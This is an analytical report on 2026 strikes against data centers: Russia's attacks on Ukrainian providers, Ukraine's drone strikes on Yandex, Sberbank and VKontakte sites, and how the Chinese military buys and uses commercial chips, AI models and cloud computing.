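Iran said its July attack on the Bahrain site was a response to the bombing of Darkhovin. Amazon had already moved its customers out, so even a direct hit would have interrupted little or no computing, military or civilian. If the claim is true, Iran attacked the data center because it was American property within reach, regardless of what ran there.

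## Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers in 2026

In September 2026 Russia began attacking data centers across Kyiv. Most were used by Ukrainian internet and hosting companies, whereas Iran's drones hit the local cloud regions of one American company. By early December Russia had claimed hits on 15 named operators or sites, and on unnamed others in Dnipro and Vyshhorod. Russia says the centers served Ukraine's army. The Ukrainian companies reported outages of internet access, websites and television broadcasts.

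### How the campaign began

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that publishes daily assessments of the fighting, says the strikes intensified in mid-September, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The earliest named target is De Novo in Kyiv. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported an overnight attack on it on September 18, in *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026). Sputnik had reported a strike on a "Palantir-linked" data center the day before, which may have been the same attack or an earlier one.

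The strikes became more frequent the following week. An attack on September 23 damaged equipment belonging to the internet providers Pavutyna and UTELS. Ukraine's digital ministry said about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). NV's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026) reports that another attack that night damaged equipment at the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost and the provider Crazy Network. Crazy Network's subscribers lost access in Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi too, more than 100 miles from Kyiv.

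Attacks then came almost daily. Russia struck Datagroup on September 25 and Cosmonova on September 26. On the morning of September 27 it hit a Kyiv data center twice, injuring three people, two of them children, according to President Zelensky (NV, *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*, 2026). Russia's Defense Ministry claimed strikes that day on centers run by Omega Telecom and by Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. It also claimed strikes on Bi-mobile and Parkovyi overnight into September 29, and on De Novo again the next night.

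| Date in 2026 | Site | Russian claim | Operator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18 and 30 | De Novo, Kyiv | Processed intelligence for strikes on Russia; later, exchanged internet traffic for the army | Not known |
| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Processed and transmitted intelligence | Center damaged, all services running from backup sites |
| September 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Same claim, made about Ukrainian data centers in general | Center shut down, several television channels interrupted |
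| October 6 (date of the statement) | Parkovyi, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky, in several cities | "Important strategic facilities" of the army | Not known |
| October 14 | Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Linked to military infrastructure | Not known |
| October 19 | Datagroup | Supported the army | One site beyond repair, customers served from backup sites |
| December 2 | A regional center in Dnipro | Gave the army communications and fast internet for processing intelligence | Not known |
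| December 3 | A center in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv | Used in the army's interests | Not known |

The two December claims come from Russian state media, RIA Novosti (2026) for Dnipro and Zvezda (2026) for Vyshhorod. Anadolu's *Rusya* also carries the ministry's statement on Dnipro. These reports are good evidence that Russia was still presenting data centers as military targets in December, but poor evidence of what it hit.

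### What Russia says the data centers did

Russian descriptions of De Novo changed between the two attacks. After the first, military commentator Yan Gagin told Sputnik that intelligence agencies logged every target in a database there and assigned each one a priority for attack. After the second, Russia's Defense Ministry called the site one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic in the Ukrainian army's interests, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

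Losing a data center that stores military intelligence would have different effects from losing an internet exchange point. If Ukraine kept its only list of targets at De Novo, a missile strike could set back weeks of intelligence work. An exchange point stores little data. Internet companies connect their networks there to exchange traffic, and if the building burns, the traffic has to take other routes, which may be slower or already full. One building could serve both purposes, but neither claim came with evidence.

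Most of the later claims are about internet connections. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar centers gave the army high-speed internet, and that hitting them had forced soldiers into an involuntary "digital detox". Some Ukrainian soldiers and headquarters quite likely use commercial internet and phone companies. But nearly every large provider in the country would have such customers, so the claim does not show that the army needed any particular building.

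Yuri Knutov, a Russian historian of air defense forces, gave another reason on state television's news site, Vesti (2026). He said the strikes were meant to stop Ukraine from using its satellite terminals. This is harder to believe, because a terminal sends its signal through a satellite to a ground station that may be in another country. The link need not go through a data center in Kyiv.

Ukrainian accounts emphasize the civilian effects. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, told NV that Russia wanted to disrupt businesses and spread panic. ISW thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win after setbacks on the battlefield ("alternative defeat mechanisms") and hoped to weaken Ukraine's economy. A Russian analyst quoted in Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) named drone control and cyber operations as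 the targets. Russia could have had all of these aims. The known damage best fits the economic one, but military damage may be underreported because armies, unlike companies, usually don't publish their outages.

### Counting the October strikes

Two Russian lists of data centers hit in October seem to conflict. On October 6 the Defense Ministry named Parkovyi, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). Sputnik's own tally at the end of the month, *Russia Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers Used to Support Kiev's Army* (2026), lists five operators, none of them named by the ministry on October 6.

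The October 6 statement most likely described September strikes. It accompanied footage of damaged buildings and gave no dates. Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026) records that the ministry had already claimed a strike on Parkovyi overnight into September 29, and the ministry had also claimed an earlier strike there. The dates of the strikes on Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky are less certain, but adding all four sites to the October total would probably count old strikes as new.

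Sputnik's tally is therefore the better guide to what Russia claimed for October. It lists six attacks on five operators: two on Ukrsibbank and one each on Datagroup, RX-Name in Mykolaiv, and Hosting-UA and Tenet in Odesa. "Five data centers" is probably too low a count of the buildings, because Sputnik places Datagroup's centers in both Kyiv and the surrounding region, and Hosting-UA's in both Odesa and the region around it. Taken literally, that makes at least seven locations.

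The tally also omits a data center on Predslavynska Street in Kyiv. On October 1, the parent company of dline.ua confirmed that Russia had destroyed the site, according to NV's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026). The attack may have come in the last days of September, or the ministry may have claimed it under another name.

Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the campaign mostly name different companies. NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists ten Ukrainian companies whose sites or equipment Russia had damaged by October 19. Only Datagroup and Kyivstar are also among Russia's named targets, and the accounts of Kyivstar differ: Russia claimed to have hit a data center, while NV reports a drone strike on the head office. The mismatch may partly arise because many companies rent space in the same data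 center. Russia might name the building's owner while Ukrainian reporters name the tenants whose equipment was damaged. One strike could then appear under several names, so neither list gives a reliable count of the buildings hit.

### Datagroup in September and October

On September 25 a Russian drone hit a business center that housed a Datagroup data center in Kyiv's Solomianskyi district. The attack killed four people and injured seven, and rescuers found three of the dead in a parking lot outside. Datagroup said that its customers' data was safe and that its services were running from backup sites while specialists assessed the damage.

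Datagroup had evidently prepared for the loss of a center. Cosmonova, hit the next day in another office building, had to shut down its center. Several television channels lost their broadcasts, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Cosmonova may have prepared less or suffered more damage. Television is also more easily interrupted than most services, because a live channel goes off the air at once unless a second set of equipment is already sending the same signal.

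Overnight into October 19, Russia attacked Datagroup again, this time with a ballistic missile. The company said the missile had "completely destroyed the equipment and infrastructure" at one of its data centers, and that the site could not return to service. No employee was hurt, and customers again moved to backup sites. NV does not specify whether this was the building damaged in September.

Datagroup's customers may have noticed little difference between the two attacks, but the effects on the company were very different. A damaged data center can rejoin the network once staff have replaced windows, cables and servers, while a destroyed one has to be rebuilt elsewhere, leaving Datagroup with one fewer site to run its services from until then.

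### How repeated strikes use up spare capacity

The customer in the earlier example needs six servers and keeps nine, three in each of three places. It can lose one place without an outage, but then it has no spares. A second loss causes an outage unless the customer has already replaced the first three servers.

The first strike in this example does no visible harm but removes all the protection against the second. "Running from backup sites" is therefore ambiguous, because Datagroup could truthfully say it in both September and October, whether it had several centers to spare or only one left.

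Strikes reduce the number of copies of data in the same way. A customer with one copy in each of two centers has only one left if a strike destroys either center. Replacing a lost copy of 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes more than four and a half days, even without interruptions. At the pace of late September, Russia could have struck several more times before the copying finished.

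A company can rebuild its reserve by renting space in someone else's data center. But if many companies do this in the same city, they become concentrated in fewer buildings, which makes each building a better target. Moving data abroad avoids this, and some companies were already transferring data from damaged servers to centers outside Ukraine, according to a BBC report cited by TechSpot.

Backup sites also need electricity. Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have struck Ukrsibbank's data center, five power plants and a substation on the night of October 14. Zelensky said the night's attacks had damaged 26 power facilities and left at least 600,000 people without electricity. The ministry's December 3 claim also listed a data center alongside two substations, including a large one in western Kyiv. When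 the grid fails, a data center switches to generators, which can run only as long as fuel keeps arriving, so an undamaged backup site could go down in a long blackout. Ukrainian companies had not reported such an outage from the October attack, but attacking the grid is a cheaper way to disable many sites than hitting each of them.

Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said in September that the military leadership had discussed how to protect data centers and that Ukraine had to "plan for the worst-case scenario". Protecting every office building that holds servers would divert air defenses from power plants and the front.

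### Signs of an effect on the army

The only direct public evidence on the strikes' military effect is ISW's September 25 assessment, which cited Ukrainian officials who had seen no indications of damage to military or state communications. This is some evidence against a large effect in about the first ten days. But the officials had an obvious reason to play down any damage, and they spoke before the strikes on Cosmonova, on the data centers in Odesa and Mykolaiv, and on Datagroup in October.

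No public report connects the strikes with a failure of Delta, Ukraine's main command software. Delta's servers are abroad, so a missile strike on Kyiv could not hit them, but it could cut the cable that a headquarters uses to connect to them. The staff would then see an old map, or none, until they found another connection. Drone crews and brigades with satellite terminals should be much less affected. If a few headquarters lost contact for an hour on several nights, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

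It is even harder to judge whether the data centers supported intelligence work. Analysts may keep material in Ukraine that the government would not allow into a foreign cloud, and some of it could be in commercial buildings, as Gagin claimed about De Novo. Russia would gain from proving this, but it has published only footage of damage. The ministry said "objective monitoring tools" had confirmed the destruction of the sites it named on October 6, but even if true, this shows only that the drones hit the buildings.

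In October, several weeks after Russia's campaign began, Ukrainian forces struck data centers belonging to large Russian technology companies. Russia had therefore not taken away Ukraine's ability to plan and carry out long-range strikes. The campaign might still have made those strikes slower or less accurate.

After the October 14 attack, Zelensky reported that Russia had used 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones. Air defense tracking had evidently continued, but a total published afterwards doesn't show whether gun crews received warnings in time. A better test would compare the share of drones shot down in similar attacks before and after mid-September. Even then, the share could fall because of a shortage of interceptor missiles, or hold steady because crews made up for delays in other ways.

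The evidence is enough to rule out a collapse of Ukrainian command, but not smaller, local delays, which are the more likely result of attacks on exchange points and internet providers.

### What copies abroad could not replace

Ukraine's transfer of state data abroad in 2022 seems to have achieved most of its planners' aims. There are no reports that the 2026 strikes permanently destroyed a state register. But many public bodies still had no cloud backup in late 2025, and Ukraine deliberately kept some records in the country, including the register of conscripts. The safety of those records depends on backups inside Ukraine and on Russia not knowing where the data is stored.

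Internet connections are much harder to move abroad than data. If a provider's equipment in Kyiv burns, a server in Frankfurt cannot put a household back online. A clerk without internet access cannot open the tax register, even if it is still running abroad. PrivatBank moved its systems out of the country in 2022, but a shop in an offline district may still be unable to take card payments.

A small company's website can run from another country as easily as from Kyiv if someone copied it before the strike. CityHost lost hardware, and MiroHost lost the building that held its equipment. How much their customers lost depended on whether the customers or the hosting company had kept a copy elsewhere. NV gives no figures for data lost.

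Air raid warnings are the most critical local service. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that the strikes had disrupted access to warnings on mobile phones, and accused Russia of attacking data centers for that purpose. An alert sent on time from a server abroad cannot reach a phone that has lost its connection, and the outage may occur during the attack that prompted the alert.

Ukraine has many internet providers with separate networks, which limits how far such failures spread. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the president, said on September 24 that strikes on telecommunications could not cut the country off from the internet completely. Providers told reporters much the same, but warned that repair costs could raise customers' bills.

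## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte data centers, October 2026

Russia's online services depend on fewer companies than Ukraine's do, and most of all on Yandex. It runs the country's main search engine, as well as maps, taxis, payments, email and a commercial cloud. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers, then a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. President Zelensky described the Yandex attacks as a response to Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

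### Five sites in eleven days

The first drones hit Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. They started a fire, and the whole site shut down. The data center occupies part of a machine tool factory that Britain sanctioned in 2024 for its links to Russia's defense sector. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, noted that Ukraine might have been aiming at the factory, the data center or both. Zelensky's statement and the choice of the next four targets suggest that the data center was the more likely target.

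The dates below come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story.

| Date in October 2026 | Site | Owner or user | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire, site shut down completely |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Site shut down completely |
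| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Not known |
| 18 | St. Petersburg area | VKontakte | Not known |

ABC News calls the Balakovo site Sberbank's data center and AI hub, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes it as still under construction. An unfinished data center has few users, so the strike probably reduced Sberbank's future computing capacity more than it disrupted current services.

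VKontakte's parent company, VK, said all its services were running normally, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) lists failures at VK among the effects of the October strikes, so the company may have understated the disruption.

Ukraine may have struck again in November. On November 24, the Russian outlet FederalPress (2026) reported massed attacks on data centers in October and November, but no November strike is as well documented as these five.

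### Why Yandex's spare capacity ran out

Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers in an accident, but Ukraine's strikes shut down two and damaged a third within four days.

Suppose the six sites are the same size and share the work evenly. For the other five to take over when one fails, each can be at most five-sixths full. If they are that full and Sasovo fails, its work fills the other five. If half of Kaluga and all of Vladimir then fail, three and a half sites are left to do the work of five, so 30 percent of the work cannot run. The real sites differ in size, and Yandex has not published how full they were.

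Yandex's notices to customers fit this pattern. On October 8 it said it had finished moving work to its other sites, which were operating normally, but that customers might have trouble creating new servers. After the Vladimir strike it said the remaining infrastructure was unstable and the platform was in "emergency mode", according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. It then advised customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely solely on switching between parts of its cloud. Three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, had agreed to help customers move. (Ukraine hit VKontakte's data center a week later, though it isn't known whether any of those customers had moved there.)

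Yandex's attempt to keep services running may also have disrupted some of them. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that outages spread during October 8 because Yandex was redistributing its server capacity. Programs that restart at a new site take processors and network links that other programs there were using, so the fire could slow down or break a service that never ran in Sasovo.

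The three Yandex sites are more than 200 kilometers apart, much farther apart than Amazon's zones in the Gulf, but Ukrainian drones could reach them all. Yandex had one day to recover between the first and second strikes, and two days before the third.

It isn't clear why air defenses near the sites failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a big country. Even a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center.

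### Payments, taxis and courts

Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company has not disclosed how many lost service. According to press reports, those affected included the property site Cian, the advertising site Avito, Russian Railways and T-Bank. Meduza (2026) also lists the website of St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and a blood sugar monitoring service for people with diabetes. Sberbank's AI assistant also had trouble because of the strikes on Yandex, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), a research group led by a professor at Aalto University and Oxford.

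Yandex Pay, the company's payment service, had copies of its account records at other sites, but some customers still could not check their balances, pay or transfer money. One complained of having no money for food. Yandex told customers their money was safe but could not say when full service would return. The copies did not help customers until Yandex had enough working machines to process payments.

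Navigation and taxi services also failed, both in Russia and abroad. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex's apps, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

Russia's arbitration courts, which are state courts for business disputes, also reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions and lost access to databases after the strikes, according to ABC News. This is the clearest reported disruption to the Russian state, though it is not known how many courts were affected or for how long.

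### Restored services and lost data

By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti (2026). Access to users' files took longer to restore. On November 19, Yandex had access to 99.55 percent of the data on Yandex Disk, its file storage service, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). By December 2 the figure was 99.99 percent, according to Vedomosti.

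Business customers fared worse. Yandex said that 2.84 percent of the data in Yandex Cloud was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Meduza estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, about ten times what Amazon reported moving for all its Ukrainian customers.

Yandex automatically kept copies of uploaded files in several data centers, but companies that rented virtual machines (shares of a server that behave like whole computers) had to arrange their own backups. Those that used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. The customers who lost data had no backup on the platform, and their servers were beyond repair. Yandex has since turned backup on by default and is spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

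Replacing the buildings and machines will take longer than restoring the services did. Experts told Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who expected months or years, and DIESL mentions reports that some capacity will never return. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

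Kommersant estimates that the strikes removed about 115 megawatts of capacity from a market already 150 to 200 megawatts short. The actual loss was probably somewhat smaller, because that figure is the combined capacity of all three sites and only part of Kaluga failed. Even after services are restored, as with Datagroup in Kyiv, there can be much less spare capacity to absorb a later attack.

### Three supercomputers and the AI setback

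The strike on Sasovo is the closest case yet to a military attack on AI development. The site reportedly held Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. The third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Both sites shut down completely, so Ukraine had taken all three supercomputers offline by October 11, intentionally or not.

Early assessments were pessimistic. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations was more cautious but also expected a setback. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips from 2020 that Russia would struggle to replace.

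In EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026), published on October 26, Yandex said it had moved all three machines undamaged to safer sites and would resume training language models on them once they were running. If that is true, Russia lost no AI supercomputer and doesn't need to replace any of those A100s. The claim is plausible, because fire, smoke and water can ruin one hall and spare the next. But Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure investors, and a fire that closes a whole data center could easily have harmed the machines.

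Yandex's two Sasovo machines were out of use for at least 18 days, from October 8 to October 26, and Galushkin for at least 15. Yandex gave no date for restarting them. Engineers have to reconnect thousands of parts after such a move, and the new sites need enough power and cooling, which are scarce in Russia. If the machines were still off in early December, Yandex had lost about two months.

A sudden shutdown does not necessarily waste the training done before it. During training, developers regularly save copies of a model's internal numbers, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one. There are no reports that Yandex lost any models, checkpoints or training data.

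The evidence therefore supports a delay to Yandex's training of weeks or a few months, not years. Most of the longer estimates are for repairing the data centers, not for restarting supercomputers that have moved elsewhere. Sberbank's delay could be longer if the drones badly damaged the Balakovo site, but the extent of that damage isn't public.

The strikes did more immediate harm to finished AI models. Yandex's voice assistant and other chatbots stopped working for many users, presumably because the servers that ran them were down or overloaded. Those users had no copies of their own, but an army running a Yandex model on its own servers could have kept using it.

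Sasovo is also a poor guide to what would happen to a leading AI developer. Martin cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and he expects almost no effect on the global AI race. Yandex could move its supercomputers in a little over two weeks, whereas a company with 500,000 chips on one site would have nowhere to put them.

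### Data kept at home

Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data on servers inside Russia. Western sanctions have also made it hard to use services hosted abroad. DIESL argues that together these policies gave Yandex and a few other companies a captive market and turned their data centers into large single points of failure.

Customers leaving Yandex had to compete for usable spare capacity, which was far smaller than Russia's total data center capacity. DIESL cites a figure of 4.2 gigawatts for that total from the national grid operator, which would make the three Yandex sites less than 3 percent of it. But much of the total consists of cryptocurrency-mining machines, which cannot run a bank's payment system or a government database.

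Ukraine had moved much of its critical data abroad in 2022, so in 2026 the data was largely safe, but some users lost their connection to it. In Russia, by contrast, users could usually still get online, but the services they were trying to reach had failed.

The rule on personal data only partly explains what went wrong. Yandex's customers could have kept backups at another Russian site, and those that used Yandex's backup tools saved all their data. The lack of foreign capacity did more to slow recovery. Companies in the Gulf restarted in Europe or Asia within days, but Yandex's customers had to look for capacity in a domestic market that was already short of it.

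Russia would also find it harder to copy Ukraine's solution, because it has fewer safe hosts. China is the obvious candidate, since Ukraine would have strong reasons not to bomb a Chinese data center. DIESL raises the possibility that Russia already relies on Chinese clouds for some state work, but has not yet established whether it does. For now, the Russian government's plans are domestic and include subsidised loans, spreading data centers more widely across the regions, and working with the Defense Ministry to protect them, Kommersant reports.

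### O'Brien's case for the strikes

Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that the Yandex strikes had immediate effects and that armed forces will now treat data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets. He expects attacks on them even in conflicts short of war.

O'Brien bases much of his case on information warfare. He believes Russia has gained more by influencing politics in the United States and Europe than with its army, and that such influence is now "far more important than tanks". If Russia runs these campaigns from data centers, destroying those centers weakens one of its best weapons.

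The evidence for that effect is thin. Cybersecurity experts cited by Meduza said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level after the strikes, and Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media because there were fewer bots. Others soon disputed the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. "Bot traffic" can include any automated visits to websites, including visits by search engines. Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine, so part of the fall may have come from its indexing programs making fewer visits. An influence campaign could also keep running on servers rented in another country.

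O'Brien also points to a Russian campaign to present the strikes as "no big deal", which he takes as a sign that Russia was worried. Russia may have been worried, but a government would also play down strikes that had done little harm.

The economic argument is better supported. The strikes disrupted payments, deliveries and thousands of businesses, and forced Russia's largest technology company to rebuild much of its infrastructure. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the strikes in a wider Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses need. Over months, such damage could reduce the money and industrial output available for the war.

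### What the 5 percent estimate misses

DIESL's data suggest that the Russian state depends on Yandex much less than the public does. Only about 5 percent of the public bodies' internet domains in the data appeared to depend directly on Yandex for email or for delivering web content.

They could check this from outside because every domain has public records that list the servers handling its web traffic and email. If a ministry's records list a Yandex server for its email, the ministry counts as dependent.

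But if the ministry runs its own email while a contractor keeps the ministry's case files on rented Yandex machines, that dependence may not appear in public records. The ministry would count as independent and still lose its files. The trouble at the arbitration courts could be an example of such hidden dependence, although the reports do not explain what failed there.

The measure also gives every domain the same weight, so a national volunteering site, which was down when DIESL published its analysis, counts as much as a tax service. It provides almost no information about the armed forces, because a closed military network need not have a public domain. It also does not cover arms factories and transport companies, which may be private but still matter to the war.

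The 5 percent figure is decent evidence that the state does not run most of its public email and websites through Yandex, but it is weak evidence about government databases and essentially none about military computing. DIESL concludes that the state's critical systems are mostly elsewhere, perhaps in government buildings or with state-linked operators, and says their location is still an open question.

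Some foreign governments look more exposed than Russia's by the same kind of measure. About 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex for email in 2025. The strikes may therefore have interrupted official work in countries that were not at war with Ukraine.

### Little sign of harm to Russian forces

In his public comments on the Yandex strikes, Zelensky spoke about retaliation and bots and did not claim that the strikes had stopped missiles or cut off headquarters. By contrast, Ukraine's drone forces claimed a military benefit when they discussed their early 2026 attack on a data center in Prymorsk, in occupied southern Ukraine. Their statement, quoted by Oladimeji (2026), said that systematic strikes on such infrastructure "disrupt command and logistics". Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase*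 describes what appears to be the same operation and says that Russian forces used the data center.

That statement also covered an airbase and an electrical substation, so it doesn't show what effect losing the data center had on its own. But it suggests that Ukraine is willing to claim a military effect when it thinks it has one. Ukraine described the Yandex strikes differently, which is slight evidence against a large effect on the army.

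Russian sources are no more informative, and Russia would have strong reason to hide a military failure. Digital minister Maksut Shadayev said his ministry was working with the Defense Ministry to protect Yandex's sites, which would make sense whether or not the army used them. Oraz Durdyev, who heads an association of Russian digital platforms, told Vesti on October 18 that Yandex and Sberbank had recovered quickly because they stored data in several places. Users were still reporting failures days later, so he overstated the recovery even of civilian services.

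Some harm to the military is still likely. Arms suppliers may have lost files or had trouble paying for parts, and soldiers may use Yandex's maps and email as other Russians do. If the fire at Sasovo damaged the machine tool factory, it could also have slowed arms production, though not by disrupting computing.

### Russia's attacks after October 18

With the VKontakte strike, Ukraine had hit data centers belonging to three of Russia's most important technology companies. The next night, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center in Kyiv. Sputnik's *Russian Strikes on Data Centers Disrupt NATO Intelligence Support for Ukraine* (2026) quotes the commentator Yan Gagin calling this a serious blow to Ukrainian intelligence. In December, CNews reported a Russian drone strike on a data center in Dnipro.

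Russia could therefore still choose targets, launch missiles and drones, and hit data centers hundreds of kilometers from its territory, even after losing much of Yandex's cloud. It continued to attack despite the threat of further retaliation.

This does not rule out a smaller effect. Data centers don't move, so Russia could have chosen the Datagroup site weeks earlier and needed little fresh intelligence to hit it. Problems with supplies or with tracking moving targets would be much harder to see from outside. Comparing how often Russia hit mobile targets before and after October 8 might reveal such problems, but only if Ukraine published its losses.

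The October strikes also do not show what would happen if Ukraine destroyed the computers that Russia's armed forces use to plan attacks. It is not publicly known where those computers are, or whether any are in the Yandex, Sberbank or VKontakte buildings.

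## The Chinese military's use of commercial cloud and AI computing

The computers that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses to plan attacks are about as hard to locate as Russia's. But the PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and researchers have collected thousands of them.

The notices can be misleading because a military can depend on a technology company in several ways, and a strike on the company's data center would affect each kind of dependence differently.

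| Arrangement | Where the military's work runs | Likely effect of destroying the company's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the company's equipment | Military premises | Nothing stops, but later orders may be delayed |
| Running the company's AI model on military computers | Military premises | The present model keeps working, but the next may be late |
| Renting the company's cloud | The company's data center | Work there stops unless a copy exists elsewhere |
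| Sharing a building with civilian customers | A commercial data center | An attack on the civilian work also hits the military work |

### Chips and models on military premises

Equipment purchases are the best-documented part of the Chinese military's use of commercial computing. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a study by the research firm WireScreen of more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, carried by BusinessWorld, found that PLA-affiliated organizations were also seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei declined to comment on military use.

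Most of this equipment seems to go to the PLA's own sites. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has analyzed thousands of the PLA's AI-related notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET's McFaul and Bresnick report that most of the documents they reviewed sought AI chips for installation on the buyer's premises.

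The PLA also runs commercial AI models on its own machines. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run two Chinese models, one from the AI company DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. It wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. The DeepSeek model has 70 billion internal numbers, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two of the sixteen chips could just about hold a copy. Once the laboratory had the chips and the files, it could keep working if every DeepSeek and Alibaba data center went dark. (The notice is only a request, and American export controls cover the H100, so the chips may never have arrived.)

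DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, which may be why it appears in PLA notices more often than its rivals. Reuters saw a dozen tenders in 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of such documents over six months, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. McFaul and Bresnick report that one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another notice was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

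Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely built intelligence tools on models from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. The use of a company's model is poor evidence that the work runs in that company's data centers, and this applies to Alibaba's Qwen as much as to Meta's models.

Chinese military thinking gives some reason to expect the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to run AI locally. According to the Jamestown Foundation, PLA experts want to use DeepSeek throughout command and intelligence, and value it for being cheap and under domestic control. An earlier CSET study suggested that the PLA might make up for weaknesses in its networks by putting AI on or near its weapons. For example, a drone that carries its own model can recognise a target without a distant data center.

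Many of the PLA's suppliers are not well-known technology companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organizations. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA won the most awards. If these suppliers also provide the computing, some of it may be on their own sites, and a planner studying Alibaba and Huawei would not look there.

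### Renting computing and sharing buildings

There is much less evidence that the PLA rents computing. McFaul and Bresnick found several requests for access to cloud resources and described one in detail. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, so the request equals about 1,140 cores running nonstop for a year. Between 10 and 20 modern servers could provide that many cores, not counting the Nvidia chips.

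This shows that at least one unit was willing to use another organization's computers. McFaul and Bresnick do not name the supplier, which could have been a state supercomputing center rather than a commercial cloud company.

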